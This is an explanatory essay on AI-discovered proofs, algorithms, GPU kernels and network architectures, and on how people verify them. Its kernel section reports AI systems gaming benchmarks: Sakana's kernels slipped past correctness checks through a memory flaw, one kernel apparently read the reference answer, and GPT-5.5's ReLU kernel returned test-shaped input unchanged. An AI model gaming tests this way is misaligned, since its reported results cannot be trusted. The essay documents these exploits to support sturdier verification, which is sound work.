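Here *p* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The code calls these shares "residuals", which is misleading because they don't measure what is left over. The two fractions add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they are not. A job that would take half of each resource scores −3. One that would take 20 per cent of the processor capacity and 80 per cent of the memory scores −5.25, although the shares add up to the same total. The rule therefore favours machines where the job would use both resources evenly, which is a sensible way to avoid running out of one while the other is left unused. It also favours machines with plenty of room, the opposite of best fit. The formula alone doesn't show how much each tendency contributes.

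Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements there confirmed the simulation and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025, the rule had been running for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of *AlphaEvolve*. It only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a mistake in it could waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine.

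Google chose this rule over one from deep reinforcement learning, which would have been a neural network. According to the paper, the code was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, and it also performed better. The choice therefore doesn't show how much performance Google would have given up for readability. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, finds the gains impressive but says that Google published too little for him to evaluate them in depth.

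Google DeepMind has since described AlphaEvolve as a core part of its infrastructure. The company's May 2026 update on *AlphaEvolve* reports new rules for managing cached data, found in two days instead of months, and a change to the Spanner database that cut unnecessary writing to storage by 20 per cent. The update includes no code for either, so outsiders can't tell whether these rules are as easy to follow as the scheduling formula.

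## Proofs and algorithms that can be checked before they are understood

Google had to run its scheduling rule, first in a simulator and then in its data centres, to learn how good it was. A computer can check a mathematical proof without a trial run by verifying that each step follows logically from earlier ones, even if nobody can explain the argument. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs faster than people could read them, and mathematicians began to accept important results because computers had checked the proofs, leaving the explanation for later.

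### How a proof checker works

Lean, the proof checker behind most of these results, is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a theorem as a formal statement, then writes a proof, which can use earlier theorems and helper programs that fill in routine steps. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules. The kernel rejects a wrong step whether it came from a person, an AI or a bug in a helper program. Authors can use the keyword `sorry` to mark a gap to fill in later, so people check that a finished proof contains no such gaps and assumes no extra axioms.

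The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it even though it was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also got past nanoda, a separately written checker, through an unrelated bug. De Moura's team fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the fault.

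People who rely on Lean often run several checkers, reasoning that they are unlikely to share a bug. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson objects that he knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error the first had missed. The copy of nanoda that accepted the Collatz proof was a week old, and nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug by the time anyone reported the one in Lean, so the proof doesn't settle whether a second checker helps.

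Lean has since added four more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them under close supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that this kernel never accepts a contradiction, provided standard set theory contains none, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Joachim Breitner, who supervised Claude, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians used the new kernel in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked to.

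### What a person still has to read

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. A person still has to read that statement and the definitions it uses to find out whether they express the intended theorem.

A proof checker can correctly accept a proof of a statement that isn't the one its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture implies that for every even number *n* from 6 upwards, there are primes *p* and *q* with *p* + *q* = *n*. An author might write this condition in Lean as (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0, which is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, and 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the second condition for every even *n* from 6 upwards. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, submitted a statement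 with this flaw to six kernels. All six accepted the proof, correctly, because the statement is true as written.

A correct formal statement does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT returned a different, correct proof, which Lean accepted. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one place, OpenAI's paper states a stronger bound than the Lean code proves. The Lean check shows that the theorem is true, but people may be reading an argument that no proof checker has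 verified.

### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) presents 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, as a puzzle about *n* switches, each either on or off. Each rule lists a position for up to three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its listed position. One rule might be "switch 4 is off or switch 7 is on". The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no algorithm is fundamentally faster: for some fixed *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

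In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it. The new algorithm decides whether a solution exists and also counts the solutions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives its running time for *n* switches and *m* rules as

(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

Each O stands for a quantity that is at most a constant multiple of the expression after it. The second exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for any fixed *c* it is less than *cn* once *n* is large enough, and the hypothesis is false.

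Dias and Lima explain the main idea with three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. If the rules had no switch in common, one could count the good settings for each rule separately and multiply, which for large puzzles is far quicker than trying everything. Here both rules mention switch 2. The algorithm therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend:

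(1 − *T*) × switch 2 + *T* × switch 3

On counts as 1 and off as 0. The number of good settings now depends on *T* and equals 5 − 2*T*. When *T* is 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts. One part has three good settings and the other has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. A separate calculation gives the line's slope at that point as −2. Following the line back to *T* = 0 gives 5, the answer to the original puzzle.

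In a large puzzle the line becomes a more complicated curve, and no value of *T* separates the switches completely. The algorithm passes on a short summary of each group of switches, such as how many are on, and tries every combination of summaries. Much of the difficulty in the proof is keeping the total running time well below 2ⁿ.

Nobody could have verified the speed-up by running the program. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider worked out from the original paper's settings that the faster of its two versions tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, which is more than any computer could store. A test on any real input would therefore run only the old method, so the result has to rest on proof.

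Szeider read the formal statement of the Lean proof that OpenAI supplied and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic reached a similar result independently. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and that Anthropic also has a Lean version. The site that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

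Researchers acted on the result before they fully understood it. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote that the hypothesis was "toast", though he had not checked the proof himself. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) soon examined how to rescue the hundreds or thousands of results that had assumed the hypothesis, using a weaker one from 1990 that the new algorithms don't refute. This required knowing how fast the algorithms run, but not how they work.

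### Simpler proofs within days

By the time Fortnow wrote his post, two other computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had published simpler proofs. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another. OpenAI's proof is about 60 pages long, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes Mazor and Pass's as 18 pages long.

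OpenAI's paper is longer partly because it gets a better result. Its main text follows the curve-reading approach, and an appendix uses a second method, combining small tables of numbers along a network, to get a sharper bound. The paper also uses error-correcting codes to handle general puzzles efficiently. O'Donnell and Kintali gave up the best bounds for simplicity, much as the physicists who simplified the neutron-star detector gave up half of its sensitivity. Mazor and Pass call their proof elementary and self-contained. They say that its main ideas are their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions.

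People often check human-written proofs before they understand them, too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on an early manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. This was roughly what a proof assistant's kernel does, and when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He properly understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

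The refutation was unusually likely to get this treatment because so much other work depended on the hypothesis. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three papers, none of which had a Lean version, because of a sign error. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts, but he expects people to produce clear versions in time. AI can do some of this work too. Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem in complexity theory, and got a better-written proof.

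### Two objects checked by calculation

Some artifacts can be checked with ordinary arithmetic, without a proof checker. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 7 for 2 by 2 matrices, and applying it twice takes 49 for 4 by 4 matrices.

AlphaEvolve's method forms 48 products, each of a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix and a weighted sum of entries from the second. It then combines these products, with further weights, into the 16 entries of the answer. Call the three sets of weights *u*, *v* and *w*. The method is correct if, for every entry *i* of the first matrix, *j* of the second and *k* of the answer,

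*u*₁(*i*) *v*₁(*j*) *w*₁(*k*) + … + *u*₄₈(*i*) *v*₄₈(*j*) *w*₄₈(*k*) = *t*(*i*, *j*, *k*)

where *t* is 1 if the product of entries *i* and *j* belongs in entry *k*, and 0 if it doesn't. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 such equations, and a computer can check them all exactly in a moment. Together they cover every pair of matrices, although no one has to multiply a single pair.

Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic later transformed the method into one that uses only rational numbers, which shows that the complex numbers were not essential. Nobody seems to have published an explanation of why 48 multiplications are enough.

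The second object is a gadget for MAX-4-CUT, the problem of colouring the points of a network with four colours so that as many links as possible join points of different colours. A gadget is a small network that represents one constraint from a problem already known to be hard. A good gadget can be used to prove that even approximate solutions to MAX-4-CUT are hard to find. AlphaEvolve's gadget has 19 variables, and some of its links have up to 1,429 times the weight of others. Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used it in 2025 to prove that guaranteeing 98.7 per cent of the best possible score is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. The lowest figure previously proved was 98.83 per cent.

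Checking the gadget means considering all 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) ways to colour it. This was too slow for a search that had to score many candidates, so the researchers also had AlphaEvolve write a faster checking program. They then confirmed the final gadget with the original, slower program, so the result doesn't depend on a checker that came out of the same search.

A reader can follow the proof that any gadget with the right scores gives a hardness result. But there seems to be no published explanation of why these particular weights work, and the theorem doesn't depend on one.

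### Errors in a human proof of 15,000 pages

Proofs written by people can also be too long for anyone to check. A finite group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that no one person had read all of it.

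In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a complete version in Lean. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of code. The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were serious enough for Axiom to single out.

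The most substantial case involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps in the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem is true, but its proof was wrong (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). Huxiu traces the error to a 1986 argument by John Walter that relied on a claim that is false for the group PSL₂(49). The error went uncorrected for forty years, although mathematicians routinely used the result. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, and proved a new theorem that fills the gap.

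The Lean version is even less readable than the original, with nearly 2,900 lines of code for every page of the original. But a reader who trusts the kernel needs to read only the theorem's statement and definitions to know what Axiom has proved. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes a map showing which papers and books supplied the proof's steps. Anyone who wants to know why the theorem is true must still read those papers, though Axiom is preparing a list of the errors in them.

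## Machine code and GPU kernels found by search

A check can cover every input of a short program, just as it can cover every case of a theorem, so a search can rewrite the program without anyone having to understand the result. A compiler translates code written in languages such as C++ into machine instructions, each of which does something small, such as copying a number or comparing two. Superoptimization is the search for a faster sequence of instructions that computes the same function. The original program defines that function, so the search starts with a complete specification.

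### Building a program one instruction at a time

The simplest form of superoptimization tries every sequence of instructions, but the number of sequences grows enormously with length. Another form makes random changes to a program and keeps most of those that lower a cost such as

cost = errors + *α* × length

where *α* sets how much a shorter program is worth. Other methods use solvers to look for a program that satisfies a logical formula.

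*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) introduced AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that treats the search for a program as a single-player game. AlphaDev begins with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. Before each move, its neural network receives the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after running that program on test inputs. The reward depends on how many outputs are correct and on the program's length or measured speed.

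AlphaDev's main targets were routines that sort three, four or five numbers, which larger sorting programs call repeatedly. Its routine for three numbers took 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version, and its routine for five took 42 instead of 46. For four numbers, it matched the human version's 28.

These results did not require reinforcement learning. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried the random-change method, which failed to find the best programs from scratch. But when they started it from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three routines and used less computing power.

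### Why 17 instructions are enough

The human version is a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The first step compares *B* and *C*, two of the three numbers *A*, *B* and *C*, so from then on *B* is never larger than *C*. The remaining steps calculate the three outputs, the first of which is the smallest number, min(*A*, *B*, *C*). AlphaDev's version saves an instruction by calculating min(*A*, *B*) instead, which gives the same answer because *C* can't be smaller than *B*.

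The table shows AlphaDev's remaining steps applied to two sets of numbers. In the second set, *B* is larger than *C*, which the first step would normally have prevented.

| Output | Calculation | *A* = 5, *B* = 2, *C* = 7 | *A* = 5, *B* = 7, *C* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | min(*A*, *B*) | 2 | 5 |
| Second | max(min(*A*, *C*), *B*) | 5 | 7 |
| Third | max(*A*, *C*) | 7 | 5 |

In the last column, the 2 is missing and the 5 appears twice. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, write that the shortcut "looks like a mistake". A programmer who saw these steps without the first would be right to reject them.

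Checking that the routine works does not require this explanation. The routine only compares and copies numbers, so its behaviour depends on their order, not their size. Three numbers can come in only 13 orders, counting ties, and a routine that handles all 13 handles every possible input. AlphaDev's evaluator tested candidates on all sequences of three elements. The team also proved that no shorter program exists, using a computer search that had to account for about 10³² programs and took more than three days. The same proof is infeasible for four or more numbers.

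AlphaDev also wrote a routine that decodes numbers in a Google data format, but the evidence that this one is correct is weaker. It runs about three times as fast as the human version. The evaluator checked it on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses, so anyone who wants to rely on it has a reason to read it first.

The DeepMind team translated the sorting routines back into C++ and submitted them to libc++, a standard C++ library with millions of users. The library's maintainers adopted them after a review, and this was the first change to that part of the code in over a decade. Sorting became up to 70 per cent faster for sequences of five elements and about 1.7 per cent faster for sequences of more than 250,000. For five numbers, the team used a 43-instruction version because it produced more efficient C++. Understanding why an instruction could be removed was also useful, because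 the same argument applies to similar steps in sorting networks of other sizes.

### Kernels for AI chips

Most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models happens in kernels, small programs that run as many parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip. A slightly faster kernel can save a lot of money, and few engineers are good at writing kernels.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel that multiplies large matrices for its Gemini models. The kernel cuts each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule for choosing the size, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, according to the company's announcement of *AlphaEvolve*. The rule affects only the tile size, so a bad choice would slow the kernel but still give the right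 product. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, by up to 32.5 per cent. It did this by editing low-level instructions that engineers rarely modify by hand, where a bad edit can change the answer.

OpenAI has used AI to write kernels for its Jalapeño chip. On selected blocks of one open-weight model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. OpenAI notes that these figures don't apply to the whole model. It doesn't explain in its announcement how the team checked that the faster code was correct.

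Such checks are harder for kernels than for sorting routines. A kernel's input can be millions of numbers, so nobody can test every case, and even a correct kernel may not match the reference answer exactly because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Fast kernels often change the order of additions, so a test has to accept any answer within some tolerance of the reference.

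### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe how language models translate an operation from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, into a CUDA kernel. The system then uses evolutionary search to look for faster versions. The team ran the system on KernelBench, a public set of 250 such tasks, and reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. For a few operations, they reported speed-ups of 50 times or more.

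Sakana published the kernels with the report, so outsiders could run them. Twitter user @main_horse tested some and helped establish that the system had found a way to "cheat". Some kernels exploited a flaw in how the test program handled memory to avoid the correctness check. Nothing in the search distinguished these kernels from good ones, just as nothing in the evolutionary search behind Layzell's NOT gate revealed that the gate depended on his oscilloscope.

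*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes Sakana's apology. The company acknowledged that the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It said it had made its correctness tests and timing code more robust. Sakana had already discarded some early results because kernels reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues also report that they had checked their top kernels over a range of inputs and looked for exploitative code. Human checks can therefore miss exploits, especially when the people checking have thousands of kernels to choose from and a good result to announce.

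Six days before Sakana's report, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a similar warning in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). METR staff inspected AI-written solutions to KernelBench tasks by hand and removed one that was far too fast. They believe this kernel read the reference program's answer from memory instead of calculating its own.

METR also dropped 45 of the 250 tasks. In some, every correct output lay between −0.01 and 0.01. The test accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that only output zeros would have passed. Other tasks had answers that didn't depend on the input. One applies softmax, which turns a list of *n* numbers into *n* positive fractions that add up to 1, and then takes the average. The average is always 1/*n*, so a kernel can return it without computing the softmax. Sakana's team knew of METR's filtering but kept all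 the tasks to compare their results with KernelBench's.

In September, the company published a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). An updated version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When the team left out tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times, which is still a substantial gain.

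### What later benchmarks do differently

The follow-up introduced a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which runs each kernel with several kinds of input and starting state and measures its speed in more than one way. Before the GPU tests, three specialised language-model checkers screen kernels for compilation, memory and numerical errors, with accuracies of 82, 80 and 73 per cent respectively. The checkers are accurate enough to save time on obvious failures, but not to replace the tests.

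Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab also revised its KernelBench benchmark. *KernelBench v0.1* has more varied test inputs and a method for spotting impossible speeds. For example, multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 GPU can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision, so a kernel that does the full calculation needs at least about 0.14 milliseconds. The lab says new exploits keep appearing after it fixes old ones, and it strongly recommends that people inspect any kernel with a high score.

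*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta and Stanford researchers, reports more problems, including one with a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard test inputs contained no negative numbers. The kernel checked whether its input had the same shape as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed, with a reported speed-up of 374 times. Anyone who knew what ReLU does would have seen the trick by reading the code.

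The researchers' hidden tests use the original inputs and three copies with every number multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. The ReLU kernel fails on the last copy. The researchers also made the comparison fairer by switching on a faster mode for matrix multiplication that PyTorch users can enable with one line of code. Together, the two changes cut GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower on average than PyTorch's. None of the other six models did better.

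Most of this drop came from the fairer comparison. On tasks that chain several operations together, comparing against the faster PyTorch mode reduced GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. Reading the kernels would not have revealed this problem, because the code was correct and the benchmark's baseline was slow. The study tested models from May 2026 or earlier without letting them measure and improve their kernels, so it doesn't show what a longer search or a newer model can do.

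### Proving that a kernel is correct

Some errors are hard to find by either testing or reading. GPU threads often share a small block of memory, and a barrier instruction makes each thread wait until the others have caught up. In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) give the example of a matrix kernel of about 300 lines with one barrier missing. Without it, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower one is still reading. The kernel may still pass every test, because the threads may happen to finish in the right order on a particular GPU.

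Their system, LARK, uses Lean to prove that a kernel computes the same function as its PyTorch reference. Human experts check a Lean model of the GPU's instructions in advance, and an ordinary program, not an AI, translates the kernel into that model. LARK first checks that no two threads can interfere with each other, and the kernel with the missing barrier fails this check. AI agents then divide the kernel into segments and write proofs that these do the same as the PyTorch operations, and Lean checks both the division and the proofs.

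The best model for each set of tasks verified 10 of 12 single-operation kernels and all five kernels that combine several operations. When the researchers introduced one error at a time into working kernels, LARK rejected all 42 faulty versions. They also tried ten kernels from published software, after small adaptations, and verified nine. A rejection means only that LARK found no proof. In the tenth kernel, which it rejected, one thread could read a number while another was changing it, but the output was still right because the kernel never used that number.

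A kernel with a LARK proof needs much less human reading, but the proof treats all numbers as exact, so engineers still have to test for rounding errors and overflow. The proof also doesn't rule out the kernel writing to memory outside its assigned area. An AI agent writes the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, and the researchers test this version but can't prove that it matches the original.

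GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel would fail this kind of check because it gives the wrong answer for negative numbers. A kernel that returns 1/*n* for the average of a softmax could pass, because its output matches the reference. Someone has to look at the task itself to see that a large speed-up on it is worthless.

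## Neural network architectures found by search

A neural network's architecture determines which operations its kernels carry out and how those operations connect. An architecture has no reference answer to match, so nobody can prove it correct the way LARK proves a kernel correct. People judge an architecture by training a network that uses it and measuring the network's performance.

A network's architecture is separate from its weights, the numbers it learns from data. The weights determine what the network does with a particular image or sentence. Someone who understands an architecture may be able to explain why networks that use it learn well, but can't tell from the architecture what any one of them has learned.

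Neural architecture search automates the choice of a neural network's structure. Its most studied designs look complicated, but most share a simple core that engineers already knew. In newer systems, language models generate both the architecture and a rationale for it. This makes the designs easier to read, but the rationale may be wrong.

### The DARTS cell

Searching for a whole network takes a lot of computation, so many methods search for a small block, called a cell, and stack copies of it. According to the survey *AutoML* (2019), hand-designed networks are also commonly built this way, and people usually choose the number of copies themselves. The best-known set of possible cells comes from *DARTS* (2018). *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Wan, Ru and colleagues, 2022) found that 19 of 24 recent conference papers proposing new search methods used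 this set or a close relative.

A DARTS cell has two inputs (the outputs of the two previous cells), four intermediate nodes and one output. Each intermediate node takes data from two earlier nodes and adds the results together. The output joins the results of all four intermediate nodes. Each connection, or edge, applies one of seven operations. Two are separable convolutions, which slide a small filter over the image in two steps to reduce computation. Two are dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps so that they cover a wider area. Two are pooling operations, which replace each small area with its maximum or its average. The seventh, a skip connection, passes the data on unchanged.

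The number of possible cells follows from these rules. The first intermediate node can only connect to the two inputs, so there is one way to choose its pair. The second node has three earlier nodes to choose from, which gives 3 pairs, and the third and fourth have 6 and 10. Each node's two edges can carry 7 × 7 = 49 combinations of operations. The total is

(1 × 49) × (3 × 49) × (6 × 49) × (10 × 49) = 1,037,664,180

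or about a billion, counting some equivalent cells more than once. A search has to find two cells. Normal cells keep the image the same size, while reduction cells shrink it and appear only twice, a third and two-thirds of the way through the network. Choosing both gives about 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ architectures.

*DARTS* avoids training candidate designs one by one. It puts all the operations on every edge at once and gives each an adjustable share of the result. It tunes the shares and the network's weights together, using separate data for each, then keeps the operation with the largest share on each edge. Researchers normally train the chosen design from scratch, so they keep only the wiring plan from the search.

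### Measuring what each operation contributes

Wan and colleagues studied what the search methods had found. They used NAS-Bench-301, a collection of more than 50,000 DARTS architectures that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The architectures came from random sampling and from more than ten search methods. The team focused on the most accurate 5 per cent, over 2,500 designs, which looked diverse when plotted.

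For each operation in a cell, they considered the cell's neighbours. These are the cells that have a different operation in the same place, or the same operation with one end attached to another node. They then calculated

importance = average accuracy of the neighbours − accuracy of the original

If a design classifies 94.5 per cent of images correctly and its neighbours average 94.1 per cent, the operation's importance is −0.4 percentage points, meaning that changing it usually lowers accuracy. If the importance is near zero, changing the operation hardly affects accuracy. Training every neighbour would have taken too long, so the team used a statistical model that predicts accuracy from the design. They counted an operation as important if its importance was more than 0.1 points above or below zero, a threshold about the size of the noise. Only a fraction of the operations met this threshold.

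Because these figures depend on predictions, Wan and colleagues checked them by ablation. They picked 30 of the top designs at random, each with 16 operations across its two cells, and disabled the operations one by one. They had to train every altered network from scratch, whereas Thompson could clamp a cell in his tone circuit and retest the circuit immediately. When they started with the least important operations, they had to disable six on average before accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. Disabling almost half of the operations in this order did about as much damage as disabling only the two most important. When they started with the most important, some networks could no longer learn at all.

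Reduction cells mattered least. In another 30 architectures, replacing the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell made no significant difference, while replacing the normal cell with a copy of the reduction cell made the networks worse. This is partly because each network in the test had six normal cells and only two reduction cells. Yet searching for a separate reduction cell raises the number of possible architectures from a billion to a billion billion.

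Four of the seven operations, the dilated convolutions and the pooling operations, were rare in good normal cells and almost never important there. Wan and colleagues suspect that pooling inside the cells is redundant because human designers had already placed pooling between the cells.

### The shared core

To find out what the important operations had in common, the team deleted all the others from each design. They then used a program to search for patterns of connections that appeared more often among the remaining operations than in random selections of the same size. Nearly all the leading patterns combined separable convolutions with a residual link. This skip connection adds one of the cell's inputs to a convolution's output, so the convolution only has to learn a correction.

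Wan and colleagues found a residual link in 98.5 per cent of the top architectures, compared with about half of architectures drawn at random. Skip connections that didn't form a residual link didn't help. Residual links and separable convolutions had both already appeared in well-known networks that people designed by hand. Residual links were the central idea of ResNet, and separable convolutions were the central idea of Xception.

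The team then tested whether these ingredients were enough on their own. They wrote two rules:

1. The first intermediate node receives both of the cell's inputs through skip connections.
2. Every other operation is a separable convolution.

A sample of 100 architectures, drawn at random from those that obey both rules, without any search, had an average predicted error of 5.24 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of the architectures in NAS-Bench-301 do better. Even the worst of the 100 would rank in about the top 5 per cent. The researchers trained 30 of them to check that the narrow range of errors was real.

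The rules are easy to state but exclude almost all possible cells. Under them, the first node is fixed, and each of the other three allows 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of operations instead of 49. That leaves 1 × (3 × 4) × (6 × 4) × (10 × 4) = 11,520 cells, or about one in 90,000. The random architectures therefore came from a very small, well-chosen region. Finding that region took data on many designs, though the team later recovered most of the same findings from just 200.

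Larger networks gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, two of the random designs had error rates of 2.27 and 2.29 per cent, while nine published designs, which the team retrained the same way, ranged from 2.27 to 2.92 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the two random designs had error rates of 24.4 and 23.9 per cent, against 24.0 per cent for the best searched design. The ImageNet comparison is looser because the searched designs' figures came from their original papers.

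Wan and colleagues also edited the nine published designs to fit the rules. They replaced the excluded operations, added any missing residual links and used the normal cell in both roles. No design needed more than four edits to its normal cell, and one needed none. Six designs improved and three got slightly worse. Noise is about 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points, so the largest improvement, from 2.92 to 2.48 per cent error, is clearly more than noise. The other five gains were between 0.08 and 0.15 points, and the losses were between 0.02 and 0.04. The safest interpretation is that the edits did no harm, so the removed features had not been helping.

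A smaller, related set of cells allowed a cleaner check. Each cell has six places for an operation and five options for each place, including leaving it empty. That gives only 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, and other researchers had trained them all. The best design for each of three image collections satisfies both rules, although the residual link made little difference on its own.

These results make the searched architectures fairly interpretable. A reader who knows the two rules can predict which parts of a cell matter and roughly how well a new cell will perform. The rules do not explain why residual links help a network learn, so a reader has to look for that explanation in research on hand-made networks.

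### Why search picked wide, shallow cells

Searched cells also tend to be wide and shallow. In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) measured a cell's depth by the number of connections on the longest path through it, and its width by the number of intermediate nodes connected directly to the inputs. Cells from five popular search methods were close to the widest and shallowest possible.

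Shu and colleagues traced this shape to the way search methods evaluate candidates, rather than to higher accuracy. Training a network fully takes a long time, so search methods score candidates after only a little training. A design that learns quickly therefore scores better than one that learns slowly, even if the slower one would be more accurate after full training.

To test this, they kept the operations in each published cell and rewired it at random. The original cells learned faster and more steadily than the rewired ones. At a high learning rate, which means larger changes to the weights at each step, one narrow, deep variant failed to learn. When they kept the wiring and changed the operations at random, the cells learned at nearly the same speed.

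They also gave a mathematical reason, using a simplified cell with purely linear operations. Training follows the slope of the error, and it can take bigger steps if that slope changes gradually. In the widest cell, every node reads directly from the input. In the narrowest, each node reads from the one before, so a change to one set of weights passes through the others. Shu and colleagues proved that the limit on how abruptly the slope can change for the *i*th node's weights is then multiplied by

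λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λᵢ₋₁

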